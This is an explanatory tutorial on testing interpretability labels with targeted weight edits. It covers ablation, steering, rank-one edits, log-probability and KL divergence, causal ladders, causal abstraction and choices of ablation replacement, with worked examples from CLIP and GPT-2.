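# Using Targeted Weight Edits to Test Whether Interpretability Labels Are Causally Correct

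## What interpretability labels claim and what a weight edit changes

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what the individual parts of a trained neural network do. Many of its results are labels, which are short descriptions, written by a person or another model, of what one part represents or does. Examples are "this neuron responds to legal language" and "this direction encodes background scenery". To test a label with a targeted weight edit, a researcher changes the labelled part, leaves the rest of the network as it was, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the label implies.

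A scenery label, for example, can be tested in CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors in one shared space. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the candidate class name whose vector is closest to the photograph's. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) split the attention weights in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder into about 4,000 directions and attached a few concept words to each. They used a language model to pick out the directions whose words concerned backgrounds, set the strength of those directions to zero, and ran the edited model on Waterbirds, a dataset that puts birds in front of the wrong habitat.

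If the label is right, the edited model has less information about scenery. A lake behind a land bird should then mislead it less often, while its handling of the bird itself should stay about the same. Accuracy rose, which is consistent with the label. But accuracy could also have risen if the direction carried something else, such as the colour blue, which tends to appear with water in photographs. In that case, the label would be wrong even though the edit improved accuracy.

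### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Weights are the numbers a network learns during training, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from each input. For example, the scenery direction belongs to CLIP's weights, and CLIP computes activations when it processes a photograph of a gull.

CLIP's image half is a transformer, the same architecture as most language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer "reads" from the stream by applying a matrix to it to get the layer's input, and "writes" to the stream by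 adding its result back in. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding the negative of that output. Because the stream is a sum, one part can be removed while the other terms from that layer and earlier ones stay in place, although every later layer then computes from an altered sum.

Two kinds of part do the writing. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. With $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

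$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, M x_j, \qquad M = W_O W_V .$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much information position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the value-output matrix $M$, the product of the head's value weights $W_V$ and output weights $W_O$, determines which information the head copies. For an image of an apple, $a_{ij}$ might link the apple's patch to the position that summarises the image, and $M$ might copy information about its redness there.

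A singular value decomposition rewrites $M$ as a sum of simple terms:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, w_k r_k^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Mx = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(r_k^\top x)\, w_k .$$

Each term is one singular direction. The dot product $r_k^\top x$ measures how much of the input direction $r_k$ the stream contains. The head multiplies that number by the singular value $\sigma_k$, the direction's strength, and adds that much of the output direction $w_k$. In the CLIP model that Gentile and colleagues studied, each head has 64 such terms, and "background" is a label for some of the $w_k$.

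The other kind of part is the MLP layer, which works on each token position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as a sum over neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(k_u^\top x)\, v_u ,$$

where $k_u$ holds neuron $u$'s incoming weights, $v_u$ its outgoing weights, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. The number $g(k_u^\top x)$ is the neuron's activation.

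A language model multiplies the final stream vector by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, every head and every neuron makes its own direct contribution to every logit. However, transformers also rescale the stream before they use it, so deleting a large term slightly changes the effective size of all the others.

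### Where labels come from

The most common way to label a component is to run the model over a large dataset, collect the inputs that activate the component most strongly, and look for what they have in common. At scale, the standard pipeline gives these inputs to an "explainer" language model, which writes the label. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) set out to improve this pipeline in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

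A second method needs no data because it projects the weights themselves onto words. For a language model, this means multiplying a component's output vector by $W_U$ and finding the tokens that score highest. For CLIP, it means comparing the output direction with the vectors for a list of concepts. Picking only the nearest concept can miss part of the meaning (a direction for "a red apple" might be labelled "apple" or "red"), so Gentile and colleagues express each direction as a weighted combination of several concepts and favour concepts that resemble one another. Their method described one direction in the next-to-last layer with five similar concepts, including "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

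The newest annotators are language models that take an activation as input and describe it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) discusses one version, the natural language autoencoder, in which one model turns an activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. The texts are informative, but they also contain verifiably false claims about the input, and further training does not reduce the rate of these claims.

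None of these recipes involves changing the network and observing the result, so they all yield correlational evidence. Activating examples show that a concept and a high activation occur together. Munigety calls this kind of selectivity "correlational by construction" because it cannot separate what the network uses from what it merely represents. Projecting an output direction onto words shows which words it resembles, but not how often real inputs contain much of the matching input direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also notes that projections through $W_U$ capture only the direct effect on the output and miss whatever later layers do with the vector. If an autoencoder's text mentions scenery, that is evidence that the description includes scenery, but it doesn't show whether later layers respond to that part of the activation.

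This seems to matter quite a lot in practice. Sharkey and colleagues recount an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples. They add that activating examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for a direction chosen arbitrarily. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also objects to methods that look only at the top of the activation range, because a neuron may have no well-defined function to describe.

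Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a component that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more words related to war, apparently because the component promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating examples would be "business", which describes the component's inputs but predicts the wrong result for an edit. To test many labels, they amplified each component and had a judge model pick the resulting text that matched its label, with texts from two other components as decoys. Labels from activating examples generally did worse on this test than labels from vocabulary projections or observed output changes, in some cases by 15 to 30%. The ranking reversed when the labels were used to predict which inputs activate the component.

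In two further results, the strength of the correlation is a poor guide to the effect. Munigety studied fifteen features (directions that a separately trained tool, a sparse autoencoder, finds in the activations) that respond to particular names in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. More selective features tended to have less causal effect, with a correlation of −0.56, though the exact figure deserves little weight with a sample of fifteen. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activations distinguish literary from AI-generated prose, and removing such neurons often improved the generated prose. One explanation given in the paper is that these neurons keep the model from writing like the texts that activate them. If so, the label "produces literary prose" would be false even though the neurons do respond to literary prose.

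### Four edits in algebra

Suppose a component multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds the result to the stream. Edit evaluations use four kinds of change:

- Ablation removes a term. To ablate singular direction $k$ of a head, replace $M$ with $M - \sigma_k w_k r_k^\top$; to ablate the whole head, replace $M$ with zero.
- Singular-value scaling multiplies a term, by replacing $\sigma_k$ with $\alpha\sigma_k$.
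- A rank-one edit adds a term that depends on the input. It replaces $W$ with $W + \lambda u k^\top$, which shifts the output by $\lambda (k^\top h)\, u$.
- Steering adds a fixed vector $m v$ to the activations while the model runs, whatever the input.

Scaling a singular value and ablating it are both rank-one edits along directions the matrix already has. Scaling by $\alpha$ adds $(\alpha - 1)\sigma_k w_k r_k^\top$ to the matrix, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ablation. In the usual rank-one edit, the researcher chooses the directions instead.

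*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, from mean ablation, which replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. A head may never output zero in normal operation, so some of the damage from zero ablation may come from giving later layers an unusual input. Mean ablation reduces that risk and removes only the part of the head's output that varies from input to input.

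For rank-one edits, the division of labour between the two vectors is important. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, put it this way: $u$ sets the direction in which the output moves, and $k$ determines which inputs trigger the move. If $k^\top h = 0$, nothing happens. If $k^\top h = 3$, the output moves by $3\lambda u$. Steering has no counterpart to $k$. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fit both into one formula, in which an edit changes a layer's output by

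$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\, h + m_2\,\Delta b ,$$

where $\Delta W$ is a change to the weights, $\Delta b$ is a change to the bias (a constant vector that a layer adds to its output), and $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strengths. Steering is the case $\Delta W = 0$.

The effect of any weight change on an input $h$ can be split into the part it adds on average and a remainder, $\Delta W h = \Delta W\mu + \Delta W(h - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average input. How much the two parts differ in effect is an empirical question. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, applied this split to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through small low-rank weight updates, on 18 language models. Across 17 tasks, the average part alone kept 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the remainder alone kept 61%. These figures add up to more than 100% because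 either part can produce most of the gain by itself. When the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher, the average part alone kept less of the improvement (74%).

Training produced these updates, so the percentages may not carry over to edits made to test a label, but the algebra does. A rank-one edit whose $k$ has a large, nearly constant dot product with almost every input is effectively steering, and it provides little evidence about whether $k$ detects what its label describes.

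### When a weight edit equals an activation edit

Some weight edits are exactly equivalent to activation edits. Elhage and colleagues observe that an attention layer's output matrix is a row of blocks, $[W_O^1, W_O^2, \ldots]$, one per head, and that the layer's output is the sum of the blocks' outputs. Setting one block to zero therefore has the same effect as setting that head's output to zero on every run. Similarly, setting a neuron's outgoing weights $v_u$ to zero is equivalent to setting its activation to zero on every run. Mean ablation with one fixed average vector can also be done as a weight edit, by setting the block to zero and adding the average as a bias.

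Steering goes the other way, from activations into weights. Since $Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)$, a steering vector that acts at every position is a change of bias, as Xu and colleagues note. In models like Llama, whose attention matrices have no biases, someone who wants to make such an edit permanent there has to add one. *WAQS* (2026) extends the trick to steering that also multiplies the activation by a matrix $A$ before adding a vector $c$. Applied straight after a linear layer, this gives

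$$A(Wx + b) + c = (AW)x + (Ab + c),$$

which is just another linear layer. If a nonlinear step comes in between, the change has to go into the next matrix along.

Beyond such cases the match is only approximate. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a general equivalence between the two kinds of edit, but it is local and first-order, and may fail for large changes. One obstacle to an exact match is that the vector $\Delta W h$ in Xu and colleagues' formula changes with $h$, so no fixed vector can reproduce it for all inputs.

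The main practical difference is that a weight edit applies to every input, while a researcher can switch an activation edit on for one prompt or token position and off again. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes weights as giving the direct effect of one unit on another "in every context in which they appear", and a change to them applies just as widely. This makes a weight edit the more demanding test. For example, if the scenery direction in CLIP also helps with printed text, zeroing it damages the model's handling of both, and a researcher who looks at enough different images may notice. An activation edit on a few landscape photographs would not reveal this.

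A weight edit is present for every input, but its effect can vary from one input to another. A rank-one edit does nothing when $k^\top h$ is zero. Gröger and colleagues point out that even a constant vector can affect inputs differently, because later layers combine it with a residual stream that depends on the input.

### Log-probability and KL divergence

Researchers mostly use two quantities to measure how much an edit changed a language model's behaviour. Suppose a model has only two tokens in its vocabulary, "lake" and "barn". After "The heron stood by the", it gives "lake" a probability of 0.8 and "barn" 0.2. Ablating a direction labelled "bodies of water" then changes both probabilities to 0.5.

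The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. The log-probability of "lake" falls from −0.22 to −0.69, a drop of 0.47, and that of "barn" rises from −1.61 to −0.69. Logarithms are convenient here because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and logits are sums of contributions from components. The ablation reduces the gap between "lake" and "barn" from 1.39 to 0.

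KL divergence summarises the change over the whole vocabulary. With $P$ for the original probabilities and $Q$ for the edited ones,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19 .$$

The KL divergence is the average drop in log-probability, weighted by the original model's probability for each token. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the value, here to 0.22.

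KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. An edit that *raised* "lake" from 0.8 to about 0.96 would also score 0.19, although the label "bodies of water" predicts that an ablation would lower it. Checking whether the change went the way the label predicts therefore requires the log-probabilities of particular tokens. KL divergence is better for measuring the overall disturbance, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used it this way when they amplified different components to compare their labels. They set the strength of each amplification so that the KL divergence from the unsteered model was the same.

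## Stating what a label predicts before making the edit

A researcher who has already seen the result of an edit can usually make a label fit it. If ablating a direction labelled "bodies of water" changes the probability of "boat", either a rise or a fall could seem to fit the label. Researchers therefore have to state what the label predicts before making the edit, and even a short label can imply several predictions.

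Suppose the label belongs to one singular direction of an attention head, and ablating this direction moved "lake" from 0.8 to 0.5 in the heron example. Someone who uses the label may be making up to four claims:

- The direction affects the output. Ablating it changes the model's predictions by more than a similar edit elsewhere would.
- The effect is the one the label names. "Lake", "river" and "pond" lose probability relative to words like "barn".
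- The direction has little other effect. The model completes recipes and tax forms about as well as before.
- No other part of the model does the same job.

These claims need different tests. Comparing the KL divergence from this edit with that from edits to other components can show that the direction affects the output. The log-probabilities of tokens chosen in advance can show that the effect is the one named in the label. Showing that the direction has little other effect requires testing the edit on text unrelated to water. Editing this direction alone can't show that no other part does the same job, so that claim requires a search through the rest of the network.

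Researchers often imply that last claim through their wording, as when they call a set of components "the" circuit for a behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, checked 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than their evidence. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of how the field words its claims than of how many of its findings are wrong.

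### A ladder of causal claims

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, puts claims about a component in order of strength, on a ladder with five rungs. Applied to the water direction, the ladder looks roughly like this:

| Rung | What a researcher would have to show |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The direction is more active on text about water. |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can tell from the activations whether the text is about water. |
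| Intervention effect | Ablating the direction lowers the log-probability of water words by more than matched controls do, on prompts that played no part in choosing the direction. |
| Specific causal contribution | The drop is larger on water prompts than on unrelated tasks, and this difference also exceeds that of the controls. |
| Mechanistic role | Tests support an account of what the direction reads, what it writes and how later layers use the result. |

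A matched control is an edit of the same kind and size, made to a component that is in a comparable place but doesn't have the label.

Researchers can show correlation and decodability without an edit. An ablation can establish an intervention effect, but even a large effect doesn't show a specific contribution unless the researcher also measures other behaviours. Huang claims only an intervention effect for five heads in GPT-2 small, because they clearly affected a copying task more than matched controls did, but didn't reliably affect copying more than arithmetic. To establish a mechanistic role, Huang would want further evidence, such as activation patching (copying activations from one run of the model into another) or tests of how the effect depends on the input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) similarly treats a mechanism as the causal chain from an input to a behaviour,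 and an ablation tests one link of that chain.

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's older ladder of causation, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues place automatically generated labels at the association level. Huang's intervention effect and specific contribution are both at the intervention level. The counterfactual level concerns single cases, such as whether the model would have refused *this* prompt if one activation had been different.

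Neither ladder includes a level for showing that a direction is the only one with its role. Researchers could fully work out a direction's mechanistic role even though a second direction, three layers later, does the same thing.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity, while amplifying the component or patching in its activation from another prompt tests sufficiency.

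A neuron can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Suppose two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both go from 0 to 1 when a text mentions water, and let $y$ be how strongly the model then promotes water words. If $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$, each neuron is sufficient, because switching on either one in a text about deserts makes $y = 1$. Neither is necessary, because $y$ drops to 0 in a text about water only if both are ablated. If instead $y = \min(h_1, h_2)$, each neuron is necessary but not sufficient, because ablating either one brings $y$ to 0, while switching on only one in the desert text leaves $y$ at 0. The label "promotes water words" is reasonable for the neurons in both networks, but ablating a single neuron supports it only in the second.

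Trained networks seem to contain a lot of the first kind of redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it overdetermination and notes that an ablation can fail to change behaviour because other pathways compensate. The researcher should therefore decide before the edit whether the label implies that the component is necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, or both. If ablating the component has no effect but activating it produces the behaviour, a backup is a likely explanation, and the next edit is to ablate the suspected backup as well.

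Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity. They treat it as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. Part of this seems easier in neural networks than in medicine, for example, because a researcher can run exactly the same prompt with and without the component. But the researcher must still choose whether to let later layers respond to the ablation, and perhaps compensate for it, or to hold them at their original values. The two versions may produce different results.

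### Predicting the sign and size of the effect

For an edit to a singular direction, the algebra gives a fairly exact prediction. Write $u_t$ for the vector that the unembedding matrix assigns to token $t$. If a researcher scales the direction's strength by $\alpha$, its direct contribution to the logit gap between "lake" and "barn" is

$$\alpha\,\sigma_k\,(r_k^\top x)\; w_k^\top (u_{\text{lake}} - u_{\text{barn}}),$$

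leaving aside the attention weights and the rescaling of the stream.

The sign of the effect depends on two dot products, and a label for the output direction $w_k$ covers only one of them. Since $w_k r_k^\top = (-w_k)(-r_k)^\top$, the decomposition is the same if both vectors change sign. When $r_k^\top x$ is negative, a direction whose $w_k$ points towards water words makes them less likely, so ablating it should make "lake" *more* likely. A prediction that water words will become less likely is therefore incomplete until the researcher has checked the sign of $r_k^\top x$ on the test prompts.

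The contribution is also proportional to $\alpha$, so the effect should change gradually with $\alpha$. In the heron example, ablation closed the whole gap of 1.39. If the direct contribution accounts for the whole gap, the gap at strength $\alpha$ is $1.39\alpha$, and the probability of "lake" should be 0.50 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.67 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.80 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.94 at $\alpha = 2$. Real models won't follow this curve exactly because later layers are nonlinear. But if behaviour barely changes between $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$ and then shifts abruptly at $\alpha = 10$, the more likely explanation is that the edit has pushed the model into a state that didn't occur in training.

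### What triggers a component and what it writes

The two dot products also correspond to two things a label might describe. One is the trigger, meaning the inputs on which $r_k^\top x$ is large, and the other is what the direction writes, $w_k$. A single test can't cover both. In the experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, one component responded to business text but promoted words about war.

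A researcher can test the trigger by ablating the direction on texts about water and on other texts. The effect should appear mostly on the water texts. To test what the direction writes, the researcher can fix its coefficient at a typical "water" value on neutral prompts and see which tokens become more likely. The label "bodies of water" passes both tests only if texts about water activate the direction and the direction then promotes water words. If the label passes only one test, it needs a qualifier, such as "responds to water" or "promotes water words".

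*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and it can be wrong about the property. The last condition suggests an especially informative edit, which is to give the water direction its "river" value during a passage about the Sahara. If the direction represents water, the model should continue as though there were a river there. A direction that correlates with water but isn't used by later layers would fail this test.

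### Choosing test inputs from the meaning of the label

The test is partly circular if the researcher runs it only on the inputs that activate the component most strongly, which are already available from the labelling stage. An ablation removes a vector proportional to $r_k^\top x$, so the edit will tend to have its largest effect on those inputs whether or not the label is right. The researcher will also miss texts about water that leave the direction inactive, which would count most against the label.

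Someone who knows the label but nothing about the component's activity should write the inputs. For "bodies of water", they might write one set of prompts about lakes, rivers and harbours, and another that shares vocabulary with the first but isn't about water, such as "bank" in a passage about mortgages or "current" in one about wiring. A third set would involve neither water nor words associated with it.

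The sets should also distinguish the label from its most similar alternatives. Joshi and colleagues observe that testing whether a model treats sentiment and topic separately requires data in which one changes without the other. For the scenery direction in CLIP, photographs of a lake at sunset and of a gull in front of a blue wall would help distinguish scenery from the colour blue.

Before making the edit, the researcher can write down the prompts, the tokens to measure, the predicted sign, the strength of the edit, the controls and the result that would count as a failure. This practice is called preregistration. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate, and *Dead Salmons* recommends that interpretability researchers do the same.

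### How much a passed test is worth

A prediction written in advance can still be too easy to satisfy. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})} .$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the label has an even chance of being right, and a right label passes the test 90% of the time. If a wrong label would pass 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a pass raises the probability that the label is right from 0.50 to 0.60. If a wrong label would pass 5% of the time, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 0.95. About seven of the easier tests would match the harder one, but only if they were independent. Tests on seven sets of photographs in which water is always blue would not be independent.

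Failing the harder test is also more informative. It lowers the probability that the label is correct to about 0.10, compared with 0.20 for failing the easy test.

Matched controls give a rough estimate of how often a wrong label would pass. If 5 of 100 unlabelled components pass the same test, a first guess is 5%. This is probably too low, because a wrong label usually belongs to a component that looked right for some reason. It might respond to something that often accompanies water, for example, and such a component will pass more often than a random one.

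The pass rate for wrong labels rises further if the researcher can adjust the edit. Suppose someone tunes its direction, strength and location until the model behaves as the label predicts. A right label might then pass 99% of the time and a wrong one 95%, so a pass would raise the probability that the label is right only from 0.50 to 0.51. Optimized edits can succeed even at attention heads picked at random. Such edits may be useful for controlling a model, but their success provides almost no evidence about a label. The researcher should derive the edit from the label and the component's own weights before looking at the outcome.

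### Causal abstraction

Researchers have a formal version of "the edit does what the explanation predicts", called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to rule out "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internals. It compares the network $\mathcal{L}$ with a simpler algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ that is supposed to explain it. A map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map $\omega$ translates each edit $i$ of the network into a change to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

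$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every edit that $\omega$ covers. In other words, editing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the edit and then running the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task from animal psychology, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, "same" or "different". A natural algorithm computes one variable for each pair and then compares them. If the input is two identical diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face, the first variable is "same", the second is "different", and the answer is no. An experimenter can then replace the activation of the part of the network that supposedly holds the second variable with its activation from a run that had two smiling faces. If the explanation is right, the network should now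 answer yes, even though the faces in the input still differ. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. In large language models the match is rarely perfect, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as *approximate* causal abstraction.

In these terms, "bodies of water" describes part of an algorithm with one variable, which is caused by text about water and produces water words. A test of the label therefore also tests the translation that ties the variable to a particular direction. In the network trained on the pairs task, researchers found no sets of individual neurons that matched the two variables, but they found a match after rotating the layer's coordinates.

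How much freedom the translation has is crucial. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, such as that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable. They then trained flexible nonlinear translations on language models with random weights, using the task of working out which of two named people receives an object. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, even though an untrained model cannot do this task.

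The proof shows only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, but the experiment measured accuracy on held-out examples. It is one of the clearest cases of a wrong explanation passing a test. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the test became much harder to pass, and accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. That restriction and edits to singular directions both rest on the assumption that networks store information linearly.

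### Four possible outcomes

Once the edit and the predictions are set, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the on-target effect (the change the label predicts) appears and whether off-target effects (all other changes) are small or large. Each outcome has an obvious interpretation and several competing ones.

| On-target effect | Off-target effects | Obvious reading | Rival explanations |
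|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Small | The label is right. | The component encodes something that accompanies the concept in the test inputs; the off-target tests were too narrow; the researcher tuned the edit until it worked. |
| Present | Large | The component does what the label says and other things too. | The edit damages the model in general; it is too strong; the label is right but too narrow. |
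| Absent | Small | The label is wrong, or the model doesn't use the component. | A backup compensates; the edit is too weak; the inputs don't trigger the component; the metric can't register the change. |
| Absent | Large | The component does something else. | A backup protects the named behaviour but not others; the code edits the wrong part of the model. |

Some of the rival explanations are easy to check. An ablation can't lower accuracy on a task where the model already scores 0%, but it can still lower log-probabilities. The code may also be faulty, as Huang found with an existing implementation that was meant to remove a single head. When off-target effects are large, a smaller edit helps because general damage and the named effect will often shrink at different rates.

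An effect opposite to the predicted one counts as "absent" here but is worth recording separately. If ablating the water direction reliably makes "lake" more likely and leaves other words alone, the direction clearly has something to do with water, but it suppresses "lake" rather than promoting it as the label predicted.

### When two explanations pass the same interventions

Even the best of these outcomes can fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

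One test used interchange interventions to look for places in the network that matched each of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways, so the interventions couldn't determine which algorithm the network was running, or where. Starting from the network instead of the algorithm didn't resolve the ambiguity either. That search found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and on average each allowed about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.

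The result held across other random seeds, network sizes and logic gates. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once lowered the count, at least up to four gates, perhaps because each neuron then helped compute more gates and fewer readings fitted everything it did.

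Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't narrow the candidates to one either. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes three standard criteria for a circuit: faithfulness (it reproduces the model's behaviour), minimality (it contains nothing superfluous) and completeness (it leaves nothing out). According to *Dead Salmons*, many incompatible circuits can be both faithful and minimal.

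It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, which have far more components but also far more behaviour to account for. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. They also consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it is good for prediction and control, which seems right for many uses of a label. If "water" and "blue" predict the same result for every edit anyone plans to make, either label will do. Otherwise, the edit worth running is one for which they predict different results. Even if the result matches the "water" label, it supports only the claim that the edited direction promotes water words, and other directions may do so too.

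## Removing a component and checking what is lost

Ablation is the simplest of the four edits. The researcher runs the model on the test prompts, replaces the component's output with an uninformative value, runs the model again, and compares the log-probabilities of the tokens that the label concerns. The result also depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the model responds, and either can make a correct label look wrong.

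### What to put in the component's place

Researchers mostly choose between five replacements, which answer different questions:

| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average output over a dataset | What does its variation from input to input contribute? |
| Resample | Its output on another input, chosen at random | What happens if it responds to the wrong input? |
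| Counterfactual | Its output on a near-copy of the prompt with one relevant detail changed | How much does the prediction depend on that detail passing through this component? |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the model least | How well can the model do without information from this component? |

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* because an ablation can harm a model in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input, while spoofing introduces false information. Later layers may process the replacement as if it came from a different input, or they may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A label normally predicts only the effects of deletion. For example, ablating the water direction should leave later layers with less evidence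 of water, but some replacements could also give them evidence of a desert.

Write $f(x)$ for the model's normal prediction on input $x$, and $f_a(x)$ for its prediction when the component's output is fixed at $a$. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f_a(x),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far apart two predictions are, for example by KL divergence. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Zero, mean and resample ablation also use replacements that don't depend on the current input, so they delete the same information. They can't do less harm than $a^*$, because the expected harm from a random replacement is an average over fixed values, and no fixed value does less harm than $a^*$. Any extra harm must therefore come from spoofing.

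Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on sentences about two named people, such as one where Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives someone an apple. The model should name John as the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component on this task, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing it had nothing to do with the information it carried.

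Counterfactual ablation also limits spoofing, because it takes the replacement value from a prompt that shares nearly all its words with the original. Optimal ablation ranked components in almost the same order as counterfactual ablation (a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation). However, someone has to design the pairs of prompts for counterfactual ablation, which is easy for a sentence about two named people in a shop but hard for a label like "sarcasm".

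The choice of dataset also matters for mean and optimal ablation. Suppose the water direction's coefficient is 3 on every prompt about water and 0 on all others. If the researcher averages over water prompts alone, the mean is 3, and mean ablation changes nothing on those prompts even though the label is right. If the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the mean is 1.5, and ablation removes the difference between the two kinds. The dataset should therefore include inputs on which the component would be inactive if the label were correct.

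Only some of these ablations can be weight edits. A researcher can build the optimal constant into the weights, like the mean. Resample and counterfactual replacements vary with the input, so they have to be activation edits.

### Why zero isn't neutral

Setting a component to zero replaces its activation with another value, which may be an extreme one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this precise for models that classify statements as true or false. For two statements that differ in one fact, let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the statement in the prompt, $a'$ its activation on the other statement, and $m$ the midpoint of the two activations. Setting the neuron to $v$ then gives the "dose"

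$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two paired sentences, and −1 sets it to its value on the other sentence. Suppose the activation is 3 for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and 1 for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Setting it to zero on the Paris sentence gives a dose of −2, which moves it further towards "false" than the Rome sentence does. On the Rome sentence the dose is +2, so an edit meant to remove the signal that the statement is false doubles it. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but when the two activations in a pair are close together, even a small difference between the mean and their midpoint produces a large dose.

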